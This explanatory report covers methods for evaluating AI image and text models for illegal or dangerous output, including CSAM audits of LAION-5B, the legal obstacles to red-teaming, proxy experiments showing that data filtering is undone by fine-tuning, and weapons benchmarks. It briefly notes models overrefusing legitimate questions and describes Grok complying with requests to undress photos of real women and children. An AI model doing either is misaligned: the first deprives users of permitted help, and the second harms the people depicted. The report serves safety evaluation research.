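LAION (2024) compared its records with 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P, plus others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching entries, including the 1,008. It called this a strict upper bound on links to CSAM known to the IWF and C3P, because many of the links were probably dead. LAION said the result refuted claims of many thousands.

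That conclusion is too strong. LAION's search used exact hashes, so it would have missed any compressed or resized copy of a known picture. It also couldn't find abuse that neither organisation knew about. Thiel had supplied 3,114 exact hashes, but they produced only 1,714 matches, which suggests that LAION's method missed some of what Thiel had found. Dead links are also less reassuring than LAION implies, since a picture that is now offline may have been online when a developer downloaded the training data.

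#### What followed

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the findings, and complained that it had heard about them from the press. Cleaning the dataset was difficult because, as Thiel pointed out, deleting only the illegal entries would have let people find CSAM links by comparing the old version with the new one.

LAION found 2,236 matches by comparing hashes, without opening the links. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which left out these matches and tens of millions of other entries that had high unsafe scores and suspicious captions. The illegal links are a minute fraction of the entries removed, so comparing the two versions of the dataset doesn't single them out.

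The models were harder to fix, since removing a picture from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version with few safeguards. The company Runway stopped distributing that version in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

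The audit also did not show how much the illegal pictures had affected the models. The report says that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult sexual activity, and that CSAM in the training data probably has some further influence (quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of the 404 Media article, 2023). A model trained on data that passed every hash check might therefore still be able to generate abuse images. Developers could also reduce that risk by not training a model on both sexual content and pictures of children, as Thiel suggested.

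The audit was possible only because LAION had published its dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have since become more cautious about disclosing their training data. Developers can run the same checks privately, but outsiders cannot verify the results. Public datasets also need continued checking. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that a later dataset, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so it could contain some of the same links.

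### Classifiers for images nobody has seen before

Hashes can't find CSAM that isn't already in a database, so Thiel's team also used a classifier, made by the child-safety organisation Thorn, that estimates the probability that a picture shows abuse. The team ran it on pictures that PhotoDNA hadn't flagged and sent the links with the highest scores to C3P, where people made the final decision.

People still need to check the results because even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when abuse is rare. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9 percent would raise nearly six million false alarms across 5.85 billion pictures, compared with a few thousand real cases. Sending only the highest-scoring pictures to C3P avoids most of the work of checking false alarms but misses abuse that the classifier scores lower.

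Unlike a hash list, a classifier could work on newly generated pictures. Evaluators would need to know its error rates on AI-generated pictures, because a classifier that works well on photographs might not work as well on synthetic ones. Age is particularly hard to determine, since even C3P's specialists couldn't always judge it by sight, and a generated person has no real age to check. Using a classifier also requires a picture, so someone must first get the model to produce one, which may itself be a crime.

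## How is a model tested for material that is illegal to create?

Developers mostly test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) indirectly, because a direct test produces an illegal image if the model can make one. They check whether a model refuses requests, test its lawful abilities separately, inspect its training data, or study a harmless subject in place of the illegal one. Each method depends on an assumption that hardly anyone can lawfully check. The UK Parliament passed a law in 2026 that could allow direct tests, but ministers don't appear to have authorised any yet.

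### The law in the United States

US federal law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. The law generally covers AI-generated images and doesn't protect companies or researchers who test models, as Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Some states protect testers. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still break federal law.

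Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, co-wrote a 2025 report that found legal risk was holding back red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. The researchers interviewed 52 people, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They included educators, police officers, legislators and victims, so only some could speak about AI companies. Interviews can show that companies fear prosecution, but not how likely it is.

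The fear also discourages research that may be legal. An engineer at Thorn, the child-safety organisation whose classifier Thiel's team used, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. Thorn also relies on partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM to check whether its detection software works, and waiting for their answers slows it down.

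Few AI companies discuss this kind of testing in public. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but it did not explain how in its published account.

The subject became more urgent after 24 December 2025, when Elon Musk announced that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, could now edit images. Users asked it to undress photographs of real women and children, and it often complied (Pfefferkorn 2026, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*). Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on legal protection for testers. In *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pixel Envy agreed that the law should change but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. Legal risk can't fully explain the failure, since a company could have lawfully found much of the problem by testing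 the tool on photographs of consenting adults.

### The law in the UK before 2026

British law was at least as strict, covering images of invented children as well as real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described creating or possessing such material as illegal "in all contexts". As a result, most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

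There are a few exceptions to "all contexts". The IWF can hold illegal images under its agreement with prosecutors, and the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have their own legal defences. None of these exceptions covered ordinary developers. The IWF (2025) pointed out that a company only checking its safeguards could commit an offence by inadvertently producing an illegal image.

The United States and Britain treat some AI-generated images differently. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that one American ruling would not stand under British law. Testers can't safely rely on such differences because they don't know before a test whether an image will resemble a real child.

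### Checking whether a model refuses

An evaluator can ask an image generator for illegal material and count the refusals, but this is legal only if the model refuses every time. Testing for text is less risky in the United States because the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions. British law also bans some written material, such as guides to abusing children.

An evaluator can avoid producing an image by testing only the software that screens requests, with the image generator switched off. The evaluator then has to assume the test requests resemble those offenders write. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), warn that this assumption may be wrong and that no public benchmark exists for checking this kind of screening. They also note that image generators are particularly vulnerable to unusual prompts,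 which a fixed list of requests is likely to miss.

The evaluator also has to assume that the screening software will stay in place. This is reasonable for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run without the screening. A refusal test measures what a system will do in its current form, not what the underlying model can do.

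*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, an industry guide from the Tech Coalition, recommends that tests stay within the law and imitate how offenders misuse systems, but these two aims conflict when the material is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### Testing the lawful parts separately

Thorn suggests that a model can produce sexual images of children if it can produce both an image of a child and an image of a nude adult. Evaluators can test for each ability without requesting anything illegal. This inference assumes that the model can combine things it has learned separately, which some models can do, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report* (2024).

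This test can be too harsh, because a model might have both abilities but be unable to combine them, or the service around it might block the result. But Kale and colleagues list preventing the combination as an unsolved problem, so a developer would need strong evidence to claim to have done it. Most general-purpose image generators can draw children, so the test result usually depends on whether the model can produce adult nudity.

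The test can also be too lenient, because a model that lacks one of the abilities today may gain it if someone trains it further. It checks only whether the model has these abilities, so it doesn't estimate how often users would obtain CSAM.

Component tests are good at revealing that a safeguard has failed. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded the training images that software scored as most likely to be unsafe. Other researchers later found, without having to request an illegal image, that the models could still produce sexually explicit images, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Another team removed pictures of people from its training data and then couldn't get its model to produce people. That result is much more reassuring, but few customers would want a model that can't depict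 people.

### Inspecting the training data

Hash matching, which Thiel's team used on LAION-5B, can find known CSAM in training data, but it can't show that a model is unable to produce CSAM. To show that, an evaluator would need to know that the data contained no children or no sexual content, and that the model couldn't infer the missing concept from the rest of the data.

Thorn and other organisations recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in pictures, using the pictures, their captions or both. On one dataset, the best method found 93.9 percent of the images that contained a child, but it also flagged 35 percent of those that didn't. On a second dataset, the best method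 found 92.4 percent and wrongly flagged 13.3 percent.

If 7 percent of two billion training images show children, the better of these methods, which misses 6 percent of such images, would leave more than eight million of them in place. Checking two billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though developers can shorten this by running some methods on many processors at once.

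Outsiders face another obstacle when a developer keeps its training data secret. Researchers can make a finished model reproduce some of its training images, but Kale and colleagues note that using current methods to look for CSAM requires prompting for it, which violates US law.

### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing children from the training data prevents a model from producing CSAM. They couldn't lawfully try to produce any, so they tested for a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, in which the glasses stood in for sexually explicit conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

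Researchers trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, CC3M with 2.3 million images and LAION-Face with 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after software removed the images it identified as showing children. The software removed about 27 percent of each dataset but missed an estimated 9,800 images of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

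Raters recruited online then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked. They did this without seeing any abuse.

The main measure was how many requests a user would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. For example, if one request in four succeeds, the user needs 11 requests.

| Model | Requests needed, CC3M | Requests needed, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
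|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompts from a template | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further on images of children | baseline + 1 | baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the task harder, but a determined user can easily make 12 requests. Briefly training the model further on images of children removed nearly all the extra difficulty. The researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that users can reach only through a company's service, and none to open-weight models.

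The filter looks more effective when judged by the ages of the children in the images. Given the template prompts, the filtered models produced children who looked more than seven years older than those from the unfiltered models, after accounting for other features of the images. An average apparent age of about 15 is close enough to 18 that some of the "successes" may have shown people who could pass for adults. The filter was therefore probably better at preventing pictures of young children than the request counts imply. Even after further training, the children from the filtered models looked 2.6 years older on CC3M and 3.3 years older on LAION-Face, although the paper's introduction gives the gap as two years.

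Another difficulty is that some of the children the filter missed may have been wearing glasses. If so, the filtered models were trained on examples of the combination and didn't have to generate it from separate concepts. A developer who had removed every abuse image would be relying entirely on the model's inability to combine concepts it had learned separately.

The researchers partly addressed this with a second stand-in, the Pokémon character Sprigatito. It first appeared in November 2022, after the version of Stable Diffusion they used was released, so the training data contained no pictures of it, as if filtering had been perfect. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from 20 descriptions. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. Perfect filtering therefore stopped people who could only write prompts,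 but not people who could retrain the model.

Applying these results to CSAM assumes that a model can produce the illegal combination about as easily as it can add glasses. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that they can't test this assumption. Their images also had to show faces, and any visible bodies were clothed. A filter that fails to prevent an easy combination might still prevent a harder one, so the study is strong evidence that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone, but weaker evidence that filtering doesn't help. Creţu and colleagues also caution that a low request count can show that a defence is too weak, but a high count can't show that the defence is strong enough, because offenders may have plenty of time and computing power.

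Even this study raised ethical problems. The researchers used public photographs of three child actors to test whether filtering stops people from adapting a model to depict a particular child. Filtering made no significant difference. The researchers didn't name the children or publish the images, and they promised to delete the models. They asked five colleagues, rather than outside raters, to judge the results. They later questioned whether photographs from social media were a good enough sign of consent.

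### Looking inside the model

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to identify models that someone has adapted to produce CSAM. Neither attempt involves generating images. Offenders can share an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what a larger model draws. Websites that host adapters usually rely on the uploader's description, user reports, or sample images to screen them.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes running the adapted model on random noise and recording its internal activity without ever completing an image. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examines only the numbers stored in the adapter and doesn't run the model. Both methods assume that adapters made for the same purpose leave similar traces, and that new adapters will resemble known ones.

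These methods could spare moderators a lot of exposure, and a website could use them on every upload. They are narrower than the other methods, though, because they may detect that someone has specialised a model for abuse but don't show whether an ordinary model could produce CSAM with the right prompt.

Researchers also need real harmful adapters to check that the methods work, and possessing them may become a crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Acting to prevent or investigate crime is a defence, but the accused must prove that it applies.

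### What the UK's testing defence allows

Sections 111 and 112 of the same Act have been in force since 29 June 2026, according to the UK government's published text. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that can provide a defence for people the Secretary of State has authorised, but it doesn't make testing legal by itself.

Authorised people could test technology to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted it to create prohibited material. This would suit a suspicious model adapter. They could also test whether technology can be used that way, which would suit a new general-purpose model. The defence could extend to activities "in connection with" testing, which might include storing and labelling the results.

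Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. For England and Wales, they include:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic artificial ones;
- possessing other prohibited images of children, such as drawings;
- making, possessing or supplying child sexual abuse image generators;
- possessing guides to abusing children;
- possessing extreme pornography;
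- sharing intimate images of adults, or creating fake ones.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. The offences all concern obscene or sexual material, so the defence wouldn't help someone testing for terrorist propaganda. The list also omits the same Act's new offence of possessing or publishing pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16. Ministers can add offences through further regulations.

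#### What the regulations must settle

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but individual authorisations need no vote. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* argues that this will let ministers respond quickly as the technology changes. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations or authorised anyone. If so, this defence doesn't yet protect a British developer who tests directly for CSAM.

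The Act leaves most of the practical questions open. Regulations may set conditions for testing or let ministers set them, and may set out how ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also impose fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum mentions the risk that an authorised tester might seriously fail to follow safety rules.

It is also unclear who will qualify. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, while AISI expects "a small number of organisations". University researchers like Creţu and colleagues might not qualify. The regulations will need to state whether a company's authorisation protects contractors who review its images.

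AISI says it will work with the Home Office to consult outside experts on safeguards, including protection for researchers' wellbeing. It hasn't said what that protection will be, and the Act doesn't mention any. Ministers could make such protection a condition of authorisation, but they have little evidence to guide them. Kale and colleagues list the effect of AI-generated CSAM on red-teamers as an open question, and the experiments on blurred images suggest that blurring alone isn't enough.

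The defence also has geographical limits. A company with staff in London and San Francisco could obtain British authorisation and still break US law if its American staff opened the results. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, concludes that a provider could still be prosecuted in Germany even if it hosted its model abroad and offered it only in other countries.

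### The protocol from AISI and Thorn

AISI and Thorn published a safety protocol in December 2025, while Parliament was still considering the testing defence. Narayan (2026), a minister answering a parliamentary question in *Artificial Intelligence*, described it as guidance titled *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*. The protocol is for developers, websites that host models, and other companies that make models available.

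The protocol recommends ways to make models harder to prompt or adapt for producing CSAM, and suggests how hosting websites can monitor misuse, control access and respond to problems. AISI presents it as a companion to the new law, since it advises companies on what to do with test results. It also identifies unsolved problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model outputs.

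This last problem affects direct testing too. If software can't reliably recognise CSAM in a model's outputs, authorised testers will have to look at more of the images themselves.

AISI acknowledges that testing a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models. The experiments by Creţu and colleagues support this, because a little further training undid most of the benefit of filtering. The developer of an open-weight model would need to test what it can do after someone has adapted it, as well as at release.

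### Should testing be optional, compulsory or forbidden?

The UK's law permits testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* calls for independent auditing at every stage of development, before and after launch.

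The argument for requiring companies to test their models is strong, because the companies that care least about child safety are the least likely to volunteer. A government could require indirect tests now, but it can't reasonably require direct tests until it has given testers a working legal defence.

In the United States, Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow "safe harbor" law that would protect companies from prosecution for good-faith red-teaming. The Department of Justice could act sooner by promising not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw such a promise, or an executive order, at any time. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts they would work on a large scale.

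Some people in Congress object that a safe harbour would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. Another fear is that offenders would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make impostors easier to exclude, but it could also exclude independent researchers, including those best placed to find faults the company would prefer to ignore.

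Direct testing also creates new illegal images. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue that creating such an image does harm even if nobody shares it. If that is right, every test that produces one does some harm. The objection is strongest when the image resembles a real child, and much weaker when the child is invented and the tester promptly destroys the image. Stored images could also leak, a risk AISI says its safeguards will address.

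The amount of new illegal material a test creates depends heavily on what the test is meant to establish. Suppose a model produces CSAM in response to 1 percent of requests designed to obtain it. A test of 3,000 requests would produce about 30 illegal images, and someone might have to review them all. If the tester stopped at the first confirmed image, the test would take about 100 requests on average and produce only one. This shorter test would give a poor estimate of how often the model fails, but the developer would know that the model needed fixing.

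## What does indirect measurement get wrong?

Indirect measurement goes wrong when evaluators count something other than the harm they care about. Human labels can correct an automated judge's errors, but they can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* uses the term predictive validity for whether a test's scores support claims about future behaviour. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easy to obtain.

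### When an easier measure replaces the harm

A model could earn a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that guards against this by including both dangerous questions, which a model should refuse, and legitimate ones, which it should answer. The models that did best on the dangerous questions did worse on the legitimate ones, which a refusal rate on the dangerous questions alone would not have shown. Most of the questions they wrongly refused were close to dangerous topics, so SecureBio suggests that developers could reduce these mistakes by better defining the boundary between dangerous and legitimate questions.

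Evaluators often use multiple-choice questions instead of directly testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The best-known set, published in 2024, is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which includes 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover background knowledge that an attacker might need and leave out anything too sensitive to publish. Each has four options, so software can mark the answers, and nobody has to obtain or read dangerous instructions.

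WMDP's weakness is that knowing an answer is different from helping someone carry out an attack. *SciHazard* criticises it for testing only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP's chemistry questions but cautions that a higher score doesn't directly show a greater ability to help with misuse.

Developers can still use WMDP to compare a new model with models anyone can already download. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the new model scored 78.1 percent on biology, compared with 83.2 to 86.4 percent for three open models. On chemistry, it scored 64.6 percent, compared with 65.9 to 76.5 percent. These scores suggest releasing the model would add little to what attackers could already learn, although its chemistry score was too close to the lowest open model's to count as a real difference. This reasoning assumes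 that models with similar scores would be similarly useful to an attacker.

#### Do the scores predict what people can do?

Two studies from 2026 compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. They got very different results, although they used several of the same models.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so the overall figure may be a ratio of odds rather than scores. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have tilted the comparison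 in the novices' favor. The models often did better alone than novices did using them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. For safety, the participants worked with a virus commonly used to carry genes into cells.

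Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models substantially helped or hindered people. It does show that most novices didn't complete the laboratory tasks even with models that had excellent scores on biology tests.

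Forecasters, including experts, overestimated how many people would succeed with language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting, to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with language models would succeed. The virologists' median was 40 percent, the least accurate of the groups. Some of the error was about novices' abilities rather than AI, because the forecasters also expected too many people to succeed with the internet alone.

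One explanation is that novices lacked practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong advice from the models also mattered. One task required participants to choose DNA fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, only some of them right, and their notebooks showed that just 33 had used the correct ones in their final attempt. Four of those 33 then used the wrong assembly method.

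Twelve people eventually succeeded, which is 21 percent of the original 56 but 41 percent of the 29 who used the right fragments and method. The practical work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But the 29 may have been more capable than the others, which would make 41 percent too high an estimate for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence of what current models can do, though it is still good evidence that test scores can mislead.

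Medical advice has the same problem. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre describes a study in which people who consulted language models about medical scenarios made no better decisions than those who used other methods. The people using models often didn't know what information to provide.

The best way to find out what a score means is to compare it with the results of such trials. One of the laboratory trial's organisers proposed running trials about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between, in a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model.

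### When the same software filters and grades

A model can look safe if evaluators grade its answers with the same classifier that filtered them. Suppose a chatbot generates 10,000 answers, of which 230 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 207 of the harmful ones. Users see the other 23. If evaluators run the classifier on the remaining answers with the same settings, it will miss those 23 again and report no harm.

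More generally, if $\theta$ is the original rate of harm and $Se_F$ is the filter's sensitivity, the harm that the grader detects among the answers users see is

$$\theta \times (1 - Se_F) \times Se_{G|M}$$

as a share of all the original answers, ignoring false alarms. $Se_{G|M}$ is the grader's sensitivity to harmful answers that the filter missed. If the grader is the same classifier, this is zero. A grader whose mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, with a sensitivity of 90 percent, would find about 21 of the 23. A different classifier trained on the same examples would probably fall somewhere in between, even if it did very well on an ordinary test.

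Indirect measurement can also give wrong results for training data. The software that Creţu and colleagues used to remove pictures of children missed about 519,000 such pictures in one dataset. Running it again would have suggested that no children remained. The researchers avoided this mistake by estimating how many pictures the software had missed and having people judge the trained models' outputs.

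OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT Images 2.5 found some unsafe pictures that the safety software had let through, so the two can't have been the same system with the same settings. But both could still have missed some of the same unsafe pictures, in which case the true rate would be higher than the reported 1.09 percent.

Circularity can also exaggerate danger. If an automated attacker learns to trigger a classifier's false alarms, and the same classifier measures the results, those false alarms will count as successful attacks.

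Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing a grader trained on different data and testing it on harmful answers the filter is known to have missed. They also need people to read a random sample of what the filter passed.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

A yes-or-no label counts every violation as equally bad. A chatbot that encourages five in a thousand users to kill themselves is more dangerous than one that insults 20 in a thousand, even though its violation rate is lower.

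In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much worse people consider some violations than others. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, with each person judging 33. Participants read a short description of each post instead of seeing the content itself, and stated how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

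In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so a simple count of violations would give far too little weight to the worst ones. Asking participants to propose fines may have exaggerated the curve, because a fine has no upper limit. The researchers had to cap the highest answers after one participant proposed a fine of $10^{17}$ dollars. Even so, a scale from 1 to 5 could make the worst material look only slightly worse than something much milder.

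People in different countries also disagreed considerably about which kinds of content were most severe. An average across countries could hide that people in one country find a model's answers much more harmful than people elsewhere do.

A label can also miss the user's circumstances. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* argues that an AI system should consider both whether advice is true and whether the particular user can safely act on it. For example, an AI may correctly say that deleting an app will stop someone from tracking a phone, but deleting it could alert a violent partner who installed it. A rater who sees only the question and answer might reasonably mark the advice as safe.

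A yes-or-no result can miss partial progress. In the laboratory trial, language models made no detectable difference by that measure. But when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of the steps were completed by a larger share of the group with language models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn this kind of progress into success.

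Evaluators can keep more of this detail by scoring the parts of a harm separately, as *SciHazard* does, and by reporting results for each kind of harm and each community. But raters agree less on severity, so detailed scores may require more raters and therefore more exposure. A reasonable compromise is to use a yes-or-no label for most answers and have people grade the severity of a small random sample of the violations.

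### Harms that no policy names

An automated judge that follows a policy can find only the harms the policy covers. If the policy forbids insults based on race, religion and sex, the judge may pass an answer that calls graduates of regional universities inferior. Kim and colleagues point out that outsiders may overlook this prejudice. Many people see a degree as a fair measure of effort, so the prejudice can look like a reasonable judgement of ability.

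Their paper also cites research in which medical professionals helped red-team healthcare AI and found serious clinical risks that technical teams had missed. But people can still miss new harms. A rater who must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" under a fixed policy has little chance to report something the policy left out, and may get into trouble for departing from the policy.

The reanalysis of the laboratory trial shows what open-ended reading can find. The original researchers sensibly recorded whether people requested the correct materials, but their category didn't distinguish people who requested only the right fragments from those who also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues discovered how much this mattered by going back to the notebooks.

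OpenAI has tried to test for unforeseen dangers indirectly, reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), EUREKA-Bench measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. The test may give early warning that a model is becoming more inventive, but it can't identify what harmful thing the model might invent.

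The most practical remedy is to give raters an "other harm" option with space to explain it, and to let some of them read answers without a policy. Evaluators can then add the harms these raters find to the policy and use the judge to look for more examples. The raters need varied backgrounds, because people who all overlook the same prejudice won't report it however many answers they read.

### Are human ratings the truth?

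Evaluators usually check an indirect measure against human ratings, but people sometimes rate the same danger very differently when the wording changes. In *Position*, a paper about using human preferences to train AI, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Software identified seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, and the researchers judged that three of those pairs had the same meaning.

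For the equivalent pairs, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls despite alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while preventing automatic shutdown.

The result depends on whether the prompts were equivalent. The request about alarms sounds like sabotage, while the one about power could come from a reckless engineer, so some difference between the scores may be reasonable, but a score of 0 is still very hard to defend. Three pairs are also too few to show how often wording affects harm ratings in general. The typical rater in the paper was inconsistent on 36.7 percent of similar pairs, but this figure is less useful because it includes the four pairs that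 differed in meaning and should have received different scores.

The inconsistent raters were also more lenient. On average, raters with above-median consistency scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. Severe raters may instead look consistent because of how the scale works. Someone who gives almost every prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a gap of more than 15 points, even if they read carelessly. If so, removing inconsistent raters would leave a harsher group, but not necessarily a more accurate one. The researchers don't show which verdicts were right or whether removing these raters would improve a model trained on the ratings.

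Employers probably can't solve the problem by screening applicants, because the raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. They could instead show raters some reworded items and check whether the scores change. This would be most useful with mild material, since every repeated item adds to exposure.

These inconsistencies can also spread to automated judges. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a content-moderation model may learn its raters' sensitivity to wording instead of a stable standard. If developers use the same ratings to build both a filter and a grader, both could pass the same dangerous request whenever it sounds technical enough. Checking the grader against more labels from the same raters might not reveal the mistake.

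#### Whose judgement counts?

Consistency checks can't settle disagreements between people who understand "harmful" differently. One rater might ask whether an answer could cause violence, and another whether it is degrading. Each rater's judgments could be perfectly consistent, and the two could still disagree on hundreds of answers.

Raters' backgrounds can affect these judgements. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, and they consider this evidence of expertise gained from experience. The higher ratings could also reflect stronger feelings about the subject, but when the harm is that people feel degraded, those feelings are part of what evaluators want to measure. Technical knowledge matters much more when evaluators are judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

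A majority vote can hide disagreement between groups of raters. If three people rate an answer and only the one from the targeted group considers it harmful, the final label will be "safe". Adding raters from the same population won't help, because the targeted group will usually still be outvoted. Evaluators should report how different groups voted, at least for harms that mainly affect one group. However, asking members of that group to rate more of the material exposes them to more abuse about themselves.

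#### Do desensitised raters judge differently?

Desensitisation might make raters more lenient, because someone who has seen thousands of violent images may come to see an ordinary beating as mild. It might also make them more accurate, since a calmer person may find it easier to apply a detailed policy. The studies of moderators described earlier show that many become desensitised, but didn't test how this affects their verdicts.

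The detachment that moderators described in Spence and Bifulco's interviews could help them decide whether an image broke a rule. Their severity grades are more likely to suffer, because a grade often depends on how bad something seems compared with everything else the rater has seen. If an evaluation relied on the same raters for a year, the model could appear to become safer when only the raters had changed.

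An employer could test whether experience changes raters' severity grades by giving new and experienced raters the same items, then repeating some of those items several months later. The test should include raters who have left, if they are willing, because those who stay may have been the least sensitive at the start. Until someone runs this test, evaluators should be cautious about treating experienced raters' severity grades as correct.

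### Which measure suits which use?

#### Comparing models

Indirect tests are usually better for comparing models, because developers can give every model the same questions and repeat the test easily. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied a method from exam design to more than 5,000 safety questions answered by 192 models. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Answers to between 1 and 3 percent of the questions were enough to predict how models would perform on the rest.

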